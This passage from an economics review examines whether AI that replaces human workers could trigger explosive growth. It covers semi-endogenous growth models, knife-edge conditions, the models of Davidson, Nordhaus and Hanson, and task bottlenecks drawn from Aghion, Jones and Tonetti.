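| 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| −2.1 | 0.68 | 0.3% |

A lower φ slows growth and makes the condition for acceleration stricter. But if labor's exponent is above 0.68, growth accelerates in every row when population rises with output, and in none when population grows independently of output. Within this range, whether growth accelerates depends on whether labor is accumulable, and φ mostly affects how fast growth is.

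The result is less clear-cut in Roodman's model, which includes capital. φ has a somewhat different meaning there, because research uses economic output instead of people as its input. If labor grows with output, and the exponents on labor and capital sum to 0.9, growth accelerates for any φ above −9. If labor grows independently of output, and capital's exponent is 0.4, growth is steady only when φ is below about −0.67. Bloom and colleagues' data imply a φ of −3 in this model, and Roodman's method gives −1.3 when the data start in the year 1000. Both values lie between the two thresholds, so the demographic transition is enough to end the acceleration.

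However, fitting the model to all 12,000 years of data gives a φ of 0.2, and at that value growth would keep accelerating even without the link from output to population. Davidson answers that 120 years without acceleration are strong evidence against such a high value today, and that the estimate may include one-off gains from better institutions. If φ did fall from 0.2 to −1.3, stopping the acceleration required both the lower φ and the demographic transition. Davidson accepts that harder research may have contributed. The case for the transition as the main cause is still good, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of φ for ancient times, and birth records show directly that richer families began having fewer children.

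### Steady growth from ever more researchers

Once population no longer rises with output, the theory needs another explanation for 2 percent growth. In semi-endogenous models, the explanation is that the number of researchers has grown fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) explain that, in practice, permanent growth in such models depends entirely on population growth, because it is hard to think of another input that can keep growing but that people can't produce. If the number of researchers stops rising and φ is −2.1, each doubling of technology takes almost nine times as long as the one before.

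Population growth in rich countries slowed during the twentieth century while income growth stayed about the same. Davidson considers this only weak evidence against the theory, because other factors offset the slowdown. Research takes time to raise productivity, more countries reached the frontier, and women and people of color gained access to jobs that had been closed to them. John Fernald and Charles Jones estimated in 2014 that the growing share of people in research accounted for 58 percent of American growth since 1950 and rising education for another 20 percent.

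None of these changes can continue forever, since the share of people doing research can't exceed 100 percent. Without the two that Fernald and Jones measured, about a fifth of recent growth would remain, or roughly 0.4 percent a year. In 2017, the economist Peter Kruse-Andersen similarly projected that income per person would grow by an average of 0.45 percent a year until 2100. At that rate, incomes would rise by about 43 percent in 80 years, compared with an almost fivefold increase at 2 percent a year. His projection leaves out the slowdown in population growth that the United Nations expects, which would reduce income growth further.

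Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible, but it isn't inevitable in these models, even if population falls. In the semi-endogenous model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), productivity and output can outpace a shrinking population if research has a strong enough effect. Whether it does in reality depends on parameters that economists have struggled to measure.

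### Why constant growth is hard to explain

Davidson prefers semi-endogenous models partly because many of the alternatives produce steady growth only if a parameter equals one exact value, which would be a suspicious coincidence. If the parameter is slightly higher, growth eventually goes to infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades to zero. Economists call this requirement a knife-edge condition.

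A well-known family of models, including Paul Romer's from 1990, requires φ to be exactly 1, which means the "fishing out" and "standing on shoulders" effects must cancel exactly. Other models require exactly constant returns to capital, including its side effects on technology. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, remarked that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

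The knife-edge argument is a good reason to doubt that growth will stay constant forever, but a weaker reason to expect a visible change by 2100, because a small deviation of φ from 1 changes the growth rate slowly. If the number of researchers is fixed and technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year, the growth rate after 80 years would be 1.7 percent with φ at 0.9 and 2.4 percent with φ at 1.1. Even in the second case, technology would not reach infinity for more than another four centuries. Values further below 1 make a larger difference: the rate would fall to 1.1 percent with φ at 0.5 and to 0.3 percent with φ at −2.1. The stronger objection to models that set φ at 1 is therefore that estimates of φ are well below it.

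Semi-endogenous models also have a knife-edge condition, because they need population to grow at a constant percentage rate. Davidson finds this less troubling as an account of the past, since population grew roughly exponentially in the twentieth century. Exponential growth also follows naturally from biology, as people reproduce in proportion to their number. But the condition fails if population growth slows as projected.

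The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models can't produce constant exponential growth without some knife-edge condition, and he generalized the result in 2010. Some knife-edge conditions are still plausible, such as constant returns to scale. Growiec agreed with Davidson on this point in private discussion.

Some economists think steady growth is less fragile. Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that the theory of growth through innovation is more general than it appears. Peretto's *Robust endogenous growth* (2018) presents a model in which growth is constant for a broad range of parameter values. Investment in better technology has increasing returns in this model, which would normally make growth explode. But the profits attract new firms, which spread the investment more thinly, and market incentives bring in just enough of them to keep growth steady.

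Davidson calls the paper impressive but has three doubts about it:

- **A possible hidden knife-edge.** The model assumes that a firm's fixed costs rise in exact proportion to its technology. Peretto confirmed to Davidson that growth would not be exponential if they rose with technology to the power 0.9, though nobody had worked through the mathematics in full.
- **An odd implication.** If a government banned new products and the economy kept investing a constant share of output in technology, output would reach infinity in finite time. Creating new firms would therefore be an enormous market failure.
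- **A poor match with real markets.** The number of firms has to grow faster than the population, whereas a few large companies dominate many industries.

Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extend the approach to economies with increasing, constant or decreasing returns to firms' knowledge. The entry of new firms again offsets the difference in returns and keeps growth steady. This makes the mechanism more general, but it doesn't resolve Davidson's first doubt, which was about fixed costs.

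Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that exponential population growth ultimately explains the recent exponential growth in income. He gives about a 25 percent chance that frontier growth continues at 2 percent until 2100 even if population growth slows, because economists may have missed a mechanism that keeps it steady. Both numbers are judgments based more on the weaknesses of rival theories than on direct tests. Davidson notes that attempts to distinguish semi-endogenous models from their main competitors often give conflicting results. His confidence in these models leads him to expect slower growth if the supply of researchers depends on human population, but also to take explosive growth more seriously if AI can do researchers' work.

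## What growth models predict when AI can replace workers

Davidson introduces the case for explosive growth with a thought experiment, the AI robot scenario, in which Google announces that it has built robots that can do anything a human worker can do, at a lower cost. The labor supply is then the number of people plus the number of robots. Robots are a kind of capital, so people can invest part of each year's output in building more of them. Higher output would lead to more labor, as it did before the demographic transition, and more labor would produce more ideas. Under this assumption, the models that Kremer and Roodman built for that earlier period imply accelerating growth for a wide range of parameter values.

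Because the scenario is extreme and those models describe the distant past, Davidson also examined models that economists built to explain the steady growth since 1900. In each, he changed how well machines can replace workers and worked out when growth would accelerate.

### Machines that do part of the work

Davidson's main model comes from a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. He added a fixed input, such as land, to make it more conservative. It has three equations:

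Y = A^η × K^α × L_Y^γ × W^(1 − α − γ)

dA/dt = A^φ × K^β × L_A^λ × W^(1 − β − λ)

dK/dt = s × Y − δ × K

Output Y, technology A, capital K, the research parameter φ, the investment rate s and the rate of wear δ have the same meanings as before. The other symbols have these meanings here:

- L_Y is the number of workers who produce goods, and L_A is the number who do research.
- W is the fixed supply of land and natural resources, which could include the energy that arrives from the sun each year.
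- η, α and γ set how strongly output responds to technology, capital and labor.
- β and λ set how strongly research responds to capital and labor.

The main difference from the simplest semi-endogenous model is that capital appears in the research equation, because computers and laboratory equipment help produce ideas. Even if the number of workers never changes, better technology raises output, higher output pays for more capital, and more capital speeds up research, which improves technology further.

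Growth accelerates without limit if

η × β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

The condition comes from comparing growth rates. Dividing the research equation by A shows that technology's growth rate is proportional to K^β / A^(1 − φ), so it rises only if β times capital's growth rate is greater than (1 − φ) times technology's growth rate. Dividing the capital equation by K shows that capital's growth rate, before wear, is proportional to A^η / K^(1 − α), so it rises only if η times technology's growth rate is greater than (1 − α) times capital's growth rate. Both rates can keep rising only if η × β is greater than (1 − α) × (1 − φ), which is the same condition rearranged.

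It can also be read as a single trip around the loop. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports η / (1 − α) percent more capital, and 1 percent more capital eventually supports β / (1 − φ) percent better technology. The loop gain is the product of these two numbers. Each trip around the loop produces a larger improvement than the last if the gain is above 1, and a smaller one if it is below 1, in which case the process dies out.

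Davidson set α and β at 0.4, because capital receives about 40 percent of income. He set η at 1 and rounded Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ to −2. The condition then becomes 0.67 > 3, which is false. The loop gain is 0.22, so a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of about 0.2 percent. This is consistent with growth not having accelerated since 1900.

The result depends heavily on φ, as the next table shows. In the table, η is fixed at 1 and capital has the same exponent in production and research.

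| φ | Loop gain with both exponents at 0.4 | Growth accelerates if both exponents exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

If φ were 0.5, growth should already be accelerating, so the steady growth of the last century is evidence against a value that high. If φ were −2, both exponents would have to rise above 0.75 for growth to accelerate. However, Bloom and colleagues estimated φ from a research equation without capital, and Davidson notes that including capital might change the estimate.

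Economists often interpret capital's exponent as the share of tasks that machines do, which would mean that growth starts to accelerate once machines do more than three quarters of the tasks in both production and research. Davidson thought this unlikely within two decades but possible by 2100. He noted that capital's share of income had risen by 5 percent in 20 years. Even if that means five percentage points, going from 40 to 75 percent at the same pace would take 140 years, so reaching the threshold this century would require automation to speed up considerably. In the AI robot scenario, capital takes over all of labor's exponent and easily passes the threshold.

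The condition has survived two faulty proofs. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the one that Aghion and his coauthors published in 2019 and another in the version in Davidson's report, and he supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, then published a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he had used as a test of what AI models could solve. The proof has three steps:

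1. Replace capital with k = K^(1 − α) and technology with a = A^(1 − φ). This removes the diminishing returns to each input from its own equation. Apart from wear, k now rises in proportion to a power of a, and a rises in proportion to a power of k.
2. Combine the two equations. Once a is large enough, it grows at least as fast as a constant times a^p, and p is above 1 exactly when the loop gain is above 1.
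3. Calculate how long a takes to become infinite. If p is above 1, the time is finite.

The last step uses the same mathematics as a model of an economy with one input and an exponent of 1.2. Output in Jones's model therefore becomes infinite by a definite date, which is a stronger result than a growth rate that keeps rising. Wear on machines doesn't change the threshold, because it rises only in proportion to k and the feedback eventually outgrows it.

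### Machines that can replace any worker

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, so in the model above AI can only change growth by changing the exponents. Davidson's more general version lets the elasticity vary, and it can take different values in production and research:

Y = A^η × F_Y(K, L)^α × W^(1 − α)

dA/dt = A^φ × F_A(K, L)^β × W^(1 − β)

Each F combines capital and labor using the formula that allows any elasticity of substitution. The exponents α and β now measure the returns to capital and labor together. A value of 1 means no fixed input limits the economy, and a value of 0.9 leaves an exponent of 0.1 for land.

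If capital keeps growing while the number of workers stays fixed, F eventually behaves like labor alone when the elasticity is below 1, and like capital alone when it is above 1. Putting labor or capital in place of each F gives four results:

| Elasticity in production | Elasticity in research | Growth keeps accelerating if | With η = 1, φ = −2 and α = β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 | No |
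| Above 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 or α ≥ 1 | No |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | ηβ > 1 − φ | No (0.9 is less than 3) |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | ηβ / (1 − α) > 1 − φ | Yes (9 is more than 3) |

Davidson writes that the two exponents add up to 0.9, but his result of 9 follows only if each is 0.9. At 0.45 each, the left side would be 0.82 and the condition would fail. At 0.9 each, the condition holds by a wide margin, and φ could fall to −8 before growth stopped accelerating. The margin depends on land's exponent being small. With φ at −2, the condition fails if fixed inputs have an exponent of a quarter or more in both production and research.

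If machines can replace workers in production but not in research, a fixed number of human scientists must supply all new technology. With φ at −2, technology then grows roughly as the cube root of time. If production has no fixed input, growth still keeps accelerating, though very slowly, because capital's growth rate rises with technology. If land limits production, growth may speed up for a while but eventually slows down.

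If AI replaces only researchers, capital can expand research without limit, but producing goods still requires people, so output can grow only through better technology. If η and β are both 1, growth accelerates only when φ is above zero. Fully automating research would therefore not accelerate growth on its own if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of research on AI that could do essentially all work. In most of the models they cover, fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone. Their finding about production is compatible with Davidson's slower case, since the growth rate can jump to a much higher level without continuing to rise.

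### Growth when technology improves on its own

A skeptic might accept that machines could replace workers but distrust any equation for how research works. The Yale economist William Nordhaus studied a model that doesn't need one. He was examining the hypothesis of a "singularity", a boundary beyond which rapid advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, as Davidson presents it, technology improves at a constant rate g for reasons outside the model, and it makes only capital more productive:

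Y = F(A × K, L)

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, capital eventually accounts for almost all production, and output approaches A × K. Capital then grows at the rate s × A − δ. Because A grows exponentially, capital's growth rate does too (apart from the small constant δ), and so does the growth rate of output. The growth rate rises without bound, but output stays finite at every date.

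A growth rate that rises without limit can still take decades to reach 30 percent a year. Suppose people invest a quarter of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and each dollar of capital initially produces 40 cents of output a year. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, output starts out growing at 7 percent and takes about 60 years to reach 30 percent growth. If technology improves by 5 percent a year, growth starts at 10 percent and takes about 22 years to reach 30 percent. The date of explosive growth therefore depends on how productive the machines are when they replace workers and how quickly they improve.

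If technology stopped improving, growth would stay at s × A − δ for as long as the machines could keep building more machines. At the same rates of investment and wear, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year to sustain 30 percent growth. That would be hard for factories and offices, but machines that copy themselves quickly might manage it.

The acceleration in Nordhaus's model requires two further assumptions. Doubling capital and labor must double output, and technology must make capital more productive. If technology improved only human labor, growth would settle at a constant rate. Adding a fixed supply of land has a similar effect. Davidson considers the function

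Y = (A × K)^α × L^β × W^(1 − α − β)

Here β is labor's exponent in production, and the number of workers is constant. Once growth is steady, output and capital grow at the same rate. This rate equals α times the sum of the rate and g, so it is αg / (1 − α).

If machines take over some of labor's tasks, α rises and β falls by the same amount. The table shows the effect when technology improves by 3 percent a year and the exponents of capital, labor and land start at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1:

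| Share of labor's tasks that machines take over | Capital's exponent | Steady growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2.0% |
| Half | 0.65 | 5.6% |
| Nine tenths | 0.85 | 17.0% |
| All | 0.90 | 27.0% |

Growth is much faster after full automation, but it doesn't accelerate further and stays just below the threshold for explosive growth. Most of the increase comes from automating the final tasks. Automating the first half of tasks adds less than four percentage points to growth, while automating the last tenth adds ten. Land's exponent matters just as much. If it were 0.2, full automation would raise growth to only 12 percent.

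### Hanson's economy of cheap computers

This version with land is based on Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which treats computers separately from other capital because their price falls much faster. Ordinary computers assist workers, while intelligent machines replace them. Investors choose how many of each to buy.

At first, intelligent machines cost too much, so nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build intelligent machines until an additional one earns no more than an additional ordinary computer. From then on, people compete with machines that get cheaper every year, so wages fall along with computer prices. People's incomes could still rise quickly if they owned a constant share of the capital.

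Hanson chose parameters he considered conservative. The exponents are 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70 percent. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves by 1 percent a year. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year.

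Steady growth before and after intelligent machines, in percent a year, is then:

- before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3
- after: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

In this model, the economy doubles every 16 years before AI can replace workers and every 18 months afterward. The numerator of the growth-rate formula becomes five times larger because falling computer prices now affect all labor, not just a small part of the economy. The denominator falls by half because investment can now add to labor as well as capital, so its returns diminish more slowly.

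The larger of these effects depends on computer prices continuing to halve every two years. If they halved every seven years, the same formula would give growth of about 16 percent. The result changes less if people keep a few jobs. If customers insist on some human services, so that labor's exponent falls to 0.05 instead of zero, the economy doubles every 27 months, which is growth of about 31 percent. Hanson also let computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage, and the main results held.

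Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves through experience in production. In that version, lowering labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth is no longer possible. It is hard to believe that an economy would explode when machines take over 4 percent of labor's contribution, and Hanson based his conclusions on the versions where technology improves on its own.

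Hanson defended growth of 45 percent against the charge of being too far outside experience by citing his 1998 projection from historical data. That projection's median date for the economy to begin doubling every one to two years was around 2025, with wide uncertainty. No such change has happened. The missed date doesn't refute the automation model, which doesn't predict when intelligent machines will arrive, but it removes the outside support Hanson offered for the 45 percent figure.

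### How much the agreement among models is worth

Older models give similar results. In Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, technology improves as a by-product of building capital, in proportion to K^η. Growth accelerates if α + η is above 1, where α is capital's exponent in the production function. If α is 0.4, doubling capital would have to improve technology by more than 52 percent for growth to accelerate. If machines did all the work and α rose to 1, any improvement would be enough.

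Davidson is right that many standard models predict explosive growth, but these models don't provide independent evidence. In nearly all of them, capital has diminishing returns because workers are scarce, and in all of them this problem disappears when machines can replace workers. The models mainly show that accelerating growth follows from widely used equations when one assumption changes, without the need for an exotic theory.

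The evidence for the equations also comes from the period since 1900, when AI couldn't replace workers. A model can match that period well and still be wrong about an economy that runs on machine labor. Davidson accepts this as a reason for doubt, but answers that Nordhaus's version, which doesn't explain technological progress, also predicts accelerating growth. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on having the right theory of research, but it could still be wrong if the models are mistaken about production, for example because they leave out an input that is hard to increase.

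### How capable the AI would have to be

The level of AI needed for explosive growth differs between models. In the Cobb-Douglas model, growth begins to accelerate when capital's exponents pass a tipping point, such as 0.75. Davidson gives this result limited weight because the tipping point disappears when the elasticity of substitution can vary. But he doesn't dismiss it, since the Cobb-Douglas function describes the last 100 years fairly well.

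He gives more weight to an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. Growth can then accelerate even if each further worker takes more capital to replace than the one before, so it doesn't require the perfect substitution of the AI robot scenario.

The amount of capital needed to replace workers depends on how far the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. If an economy with one unit each of capital and labor, equally weighted, lost all its workers, keeping output unchanged would require twice as much capital under perfect substitution and four times as much at an elasticity of 2. It would require 32 times as much at 1.25 and more than 2,000 times as much at 1.1. An elasticity slightly above 1 therefore meets the mathematical condition for accelerating growth but might make no visible difference for a very long time. Explosive growth by 2100 would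 require machines that can replace people at a reasonable cost, though perhaps the cost would not have to be the same in every job.

Davidson gives the most weight to how quickly AI automates separate tasks, because AI will probably replace people more easily in some jobs than in others. In the task-based model he uses, a single burst of automation raises growth only temporarily, and faster growth lasts only if automation continues. AI could drive this automation by doing the tasks itself or by helping invent other machines that do them.

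Overall, he thinks explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including producing goods and services, doing research and putting new technologies to use. AI that wrote scientific papers but couldn't help build or run factories would not be enough. For his later probability estimate, he used a simpler threshold, a "virtual worker" that can do any task a top human could do remotely.

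He calls all of these thresholds highly speculative. They also apply only if nothing outside the models, such as regulation, holds growth back.

### The objection that output can't be infinite

In several of these models, output reaches infinity on a particular date. Robert Solow once remarked that passing every limit by a given date is very different from passing every limit eventually. Since infinite output is impossible, a critic can question whether to trust these models' less extreme predictions.

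Davidson answers that theories often work only within certain limits. Newtonian mechanics fails for objects that move close to the speed of light, but engineers can still use it to design bridges. There is also reason to expect the growth equations to fail, because the loop from output to capital to better technology must end when people are using the available physical resources as well as possible. A theory with a known limit is more credible than one that simply gives absurd answers.

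Explosive growth can occur in models where output stays finite, such as Nordhaus's, where the growth rate has no upper limit, and Hanson's, where it settles at a high constant rate. Davidson also cites a 2020 model by Growiec in which growth rises significantly but the rate stays finite.

These replies answer the objection as a general reason to reject the models, but they don't show that the limits are far enough away to allow explosive growth. In Roodman's equation, for example, growth rises from 3 to 30 percent while the economy becomes about 66 times larger, and output becomes infinite about six years later. Someone who expects explosive growth on this path has to believe that an economy 66 times the size of today's is physically possible and that nothing will slow growth before then. Neither belief depends on whether output could be infinite.

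### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models try to describe the transition itself, which the older ones mostly skip. Hanson, for example, assumes that people can produce any amount of capital instantly and use it at once. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, drops this assumption. It connects three parts that earlier work had treated separately:

- **AI development.** Progress depends on computing power and on better algorithms.
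- **Automation.** More advanced AI takes over more of the work that people do.
- **Economic growth.** This part is a semi-endogenous model that also determines how much people invest. It includes adjustment costs, so expanding capital quickly is more expensive.

In *GATE*, investment pays for computing power, which leads to more capable AI, and the extra output from automation can pay for further investment. The model is more a tool for exploring scenarios than a single forecast. Epoch AI put it online so that users can change the parameters and policies and see how growth changes. It can show which assumptions lead to explosive growth and how long the transition would take under them, but not which assumptions are correct.

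*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that affect one another, whereas the 2021 models treat technology as a single quantity with a single φ. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither could do so alone.

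Davidson's 2021 report already contained a small model based on a similar idea. The model has one technology for producing ordinary goods and another for building AI systems more cheaply. If φ is above zero for the second technology, the number of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate. Their research then also speeds up ordinary technology, however hard new ideas are to find there. A low φ for the whole economy therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, because φ in computing could matter more than the average.

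The 2026 paper also includes a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The 2021 Cobb-Douglas model required far more automation, with machines doing three quarters of all tasks in both production and research. The six-year figure comes from a deliberately simple model and depends heavily on how fast automation advances. The simulation is better read as evidence that loops between sectors can greatly reduce the automation required than as a forecast of when a singularity would occur.

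Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden's mathematical work for this line of research also informs Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself:

| Feedback loop | Chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | About 50% |
| AI improves chip technology | About 65% |
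| AI helps produce more chips | About 80% |

Forethought considers acceleration even more likely when all three loops operate together. These judgments are about AI progress, not GWP. AI could improve at an accelerating rate for years while the rest of the economy struggled to use it.

In models where the remaining human tasks matter more, explosive growth comes much later. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also find that AI may lead to explosive growth, but with a delay of about 75 years, because slowly improving tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

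## Tasks that resist automation and research that gets harder

A few slowly improving tasks can hold back a whole economy if nothing else can take their place. Davidson gives the example of a cheese sandwich, which requires making bread, making cheese and putting the two together. If machines make the bread and cheese almost instantly but people still assemble the sandwiches by hand, the supply of sandwiches depends on how fast people can assemble them.

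*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this reasoning to the whole economy and is the source of Davidson's main growth model. It treats AI as the latest form of automation, a process that began more than 200 years ago. In the paper's model, output comes from many tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. The tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. If the amount of any one task stays fixed, total output has a ceiling, however well people and machines do everything else.

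### How much one slow task matters

With n equally important tasks, output is

Y = ((Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task, and σ is now the elasticity between tasks, not the one between capital and labor. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten workers, each doing one unit of a different task, so that output is 1. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do 1,000 units of each, which makes those tasks nearly free. The effect on output depends on σ and on what happens to the nine displaced workers:

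| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 92 |

With σ at 0.3, making nine of ten tasks almost free raises output only 2.7-fold if the displaced workers stop working, the same increase as 33 years of ordinary growth at 3 percent a year. If they all move to the last task and do it as well as the workers already there, output rises 27-fold. How much a bottleneck limits output therefore depends heavily on whether people can switch to the work that machines can't do.

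This model can explain why a century of automation hasn't raised the growth rate. Farming once made up a large part of the economy, so better farming raised total output a lot. Once machines had made food cheap and people had enough of it, they spent most of their extra income on other things. Farming is now such a small part of rich economies that further improvements hardly affect their growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who found that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Overall growth then depends mostly on the slower sectors.

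If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, output per worker grows at about x / (1 − σ) in the steady state. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces 2 percent growth. Growth of 30 percent would require machines to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Davidson accepts that AI would therefore leave growth unchanged if it only continued the past pace of automation.

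### Can growth explode before machines do everything?

Davidson thinks AI might eventually automate every essential task. People have a finite set of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, and machines that matched all of them would learn any new task just as quickly. Long before then, AI could do an enormous amount of thinking about how to automate the remaining tasks, and firms could reorganize their work to avoid the tasks that machines still couldn't do. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible in the long run, but it gives no reason to expect the last tasks to be automated before 2100.

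Growth could also keep accelerating without full automation if the pace of automation rose. If machines automated half of the remaining tasks in the first year, two thirds in the second and three quarters in the third, the automated share would reach 50, 83 and then 96 percent. Some work would always be left, but this bottleneck would shrink by a larger fraction each year. The machines would also have to keep improving, because investment in machines of a fixed quality can't raise growth without limit. Davidson thinks a rising pace may be as plausible as a constant one, but offers no evidence for either.

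His third reply is that growth could surge before the bottleneck takes effect. Suppose human carers are the one input machines can never replace. Carers would eventually account for most spending, and growth would slow to the rate at which care improved. But while care was still a small part of the economy, output of everything else could grow explosively. Aghion and colleagues also accept that more automation may raise growth even if some tasks are never automated.

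In the ten-task example, a 27-fold increase in output is enough for about 12 years of growth at 30 percent a year, while a 2.7-fold increase is enough for less than four. If the 27-fold increase took 50 years, growth would average only about 7 percent a year. A permanent bottleneck therefore still allows a period of explosive growth, but only if automation and the building of machines happen within a decade or so.

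The model may also exaggerate the problem, because it has no good way to represent new kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek noticed that adding a task to the model can only lower output, since every task is essential. In reality, people usually adopt a new activity because it is useful.

### Work for people and tasks with a ceiling

People may want other people to do certain jobs, such as Davidson's examples of carers, athletes and priests, even when machines could do them. In the task-based model, spending on such work would approach 100 percent of income as everything else became cheap. Davidson doubts that the share would rise that far, because machines could control resources and make weapons, and competing groups would be unlikely to let their spending on these fall to almost nothing. If automated tasks instead kept a constant share of spending, growth could still accelerate, but the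 share would have to be large. In the Cobb-Douglas model with φ at −2, it would have to exceed three quarters.

Davidson also argues that one group without a preference for human workers could grow explosively and eventually drive GWP growth. A group that started with 1 percent of GWP and grew by 30 percent a year would overtake the rest of the world in about 20 years if everyone else grew by 3 percent. It would need enough land, energy and materials, and other countries would have to allow it.

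*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) suggests that people who raise this objection may not be taking seriously the idea of AI that can flexibly replace human labor. That is a good reply if customers only want the quality that people provide today, but it doesn't work for someone who wants a human priest, because a more capable machine still isn't human.

Aghion and colleagues also raise the possibility that physical limits might cap productivity in an essential task, which would eventually cap TFP for the whole economy. Davidson calls these "Baumol tasks". He agrees that TFP must stop rising at some point, but he argues that the limit may be far away, and that if machines did all the work, the economy could still grow quickly by building more of them. He also finds it telling that none of the economy's many essential tasks has yet ended TFP growth.

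That record is less reassuring for an economy growing at 30 percent a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply output by about as much as American income per person grew between 1870 and 2016. Limits too distant to matter in the past could quickly become important. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that critics who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. They reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against high confidence in that estimate.

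### What past automation implies

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American data to estimate how much bottlenecks, which they call "weak links", would slow growth. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Most studies estimate an elasticity between capital and labor below 1, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital-labor elasticity also reflects firms moving tasks from workers to machines.

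Spending on computers supports their view. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful, but the share of business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen. But computers mostly assisted workers during this period, and AI that could do entire jobs might have a different effect.

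Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of automating some tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so automating it completely would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and automating all of it would raise GDP by about 19 percent (their paper gives 18). This estimate leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they doubled the labor available for the remaining tasks, the same production function would give an increase of about 48 percent, which is still only as much as 13 years of growth at 3 percent.

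The full model lets automation speed up over time, because automation leads to more ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti ran it with two sets of assumptions:

| | Machines improve as in the whole private sector | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
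| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

Both columns use an elasticity of 0.3, so the difference between slow growth this century and an explosion within 40 years comes entirely from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. In this model, weak links delay explosive growth but prevent it only if people must do some essential work forever.

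The model is also close to a tipping point. When the share of work that people do shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if a measure of increasing returns is above 1. That measure is roughly

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

where 0.5 is the percentage by which people improve at their tasks each year, 1.43 is 1 / (1 − σ) and 3 is total output growth in percent. In the private-sector case, machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and the result is just under 1. Growth would then settle at about 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. In the computer case, the automation rate is 4 percent and the result is about 2.

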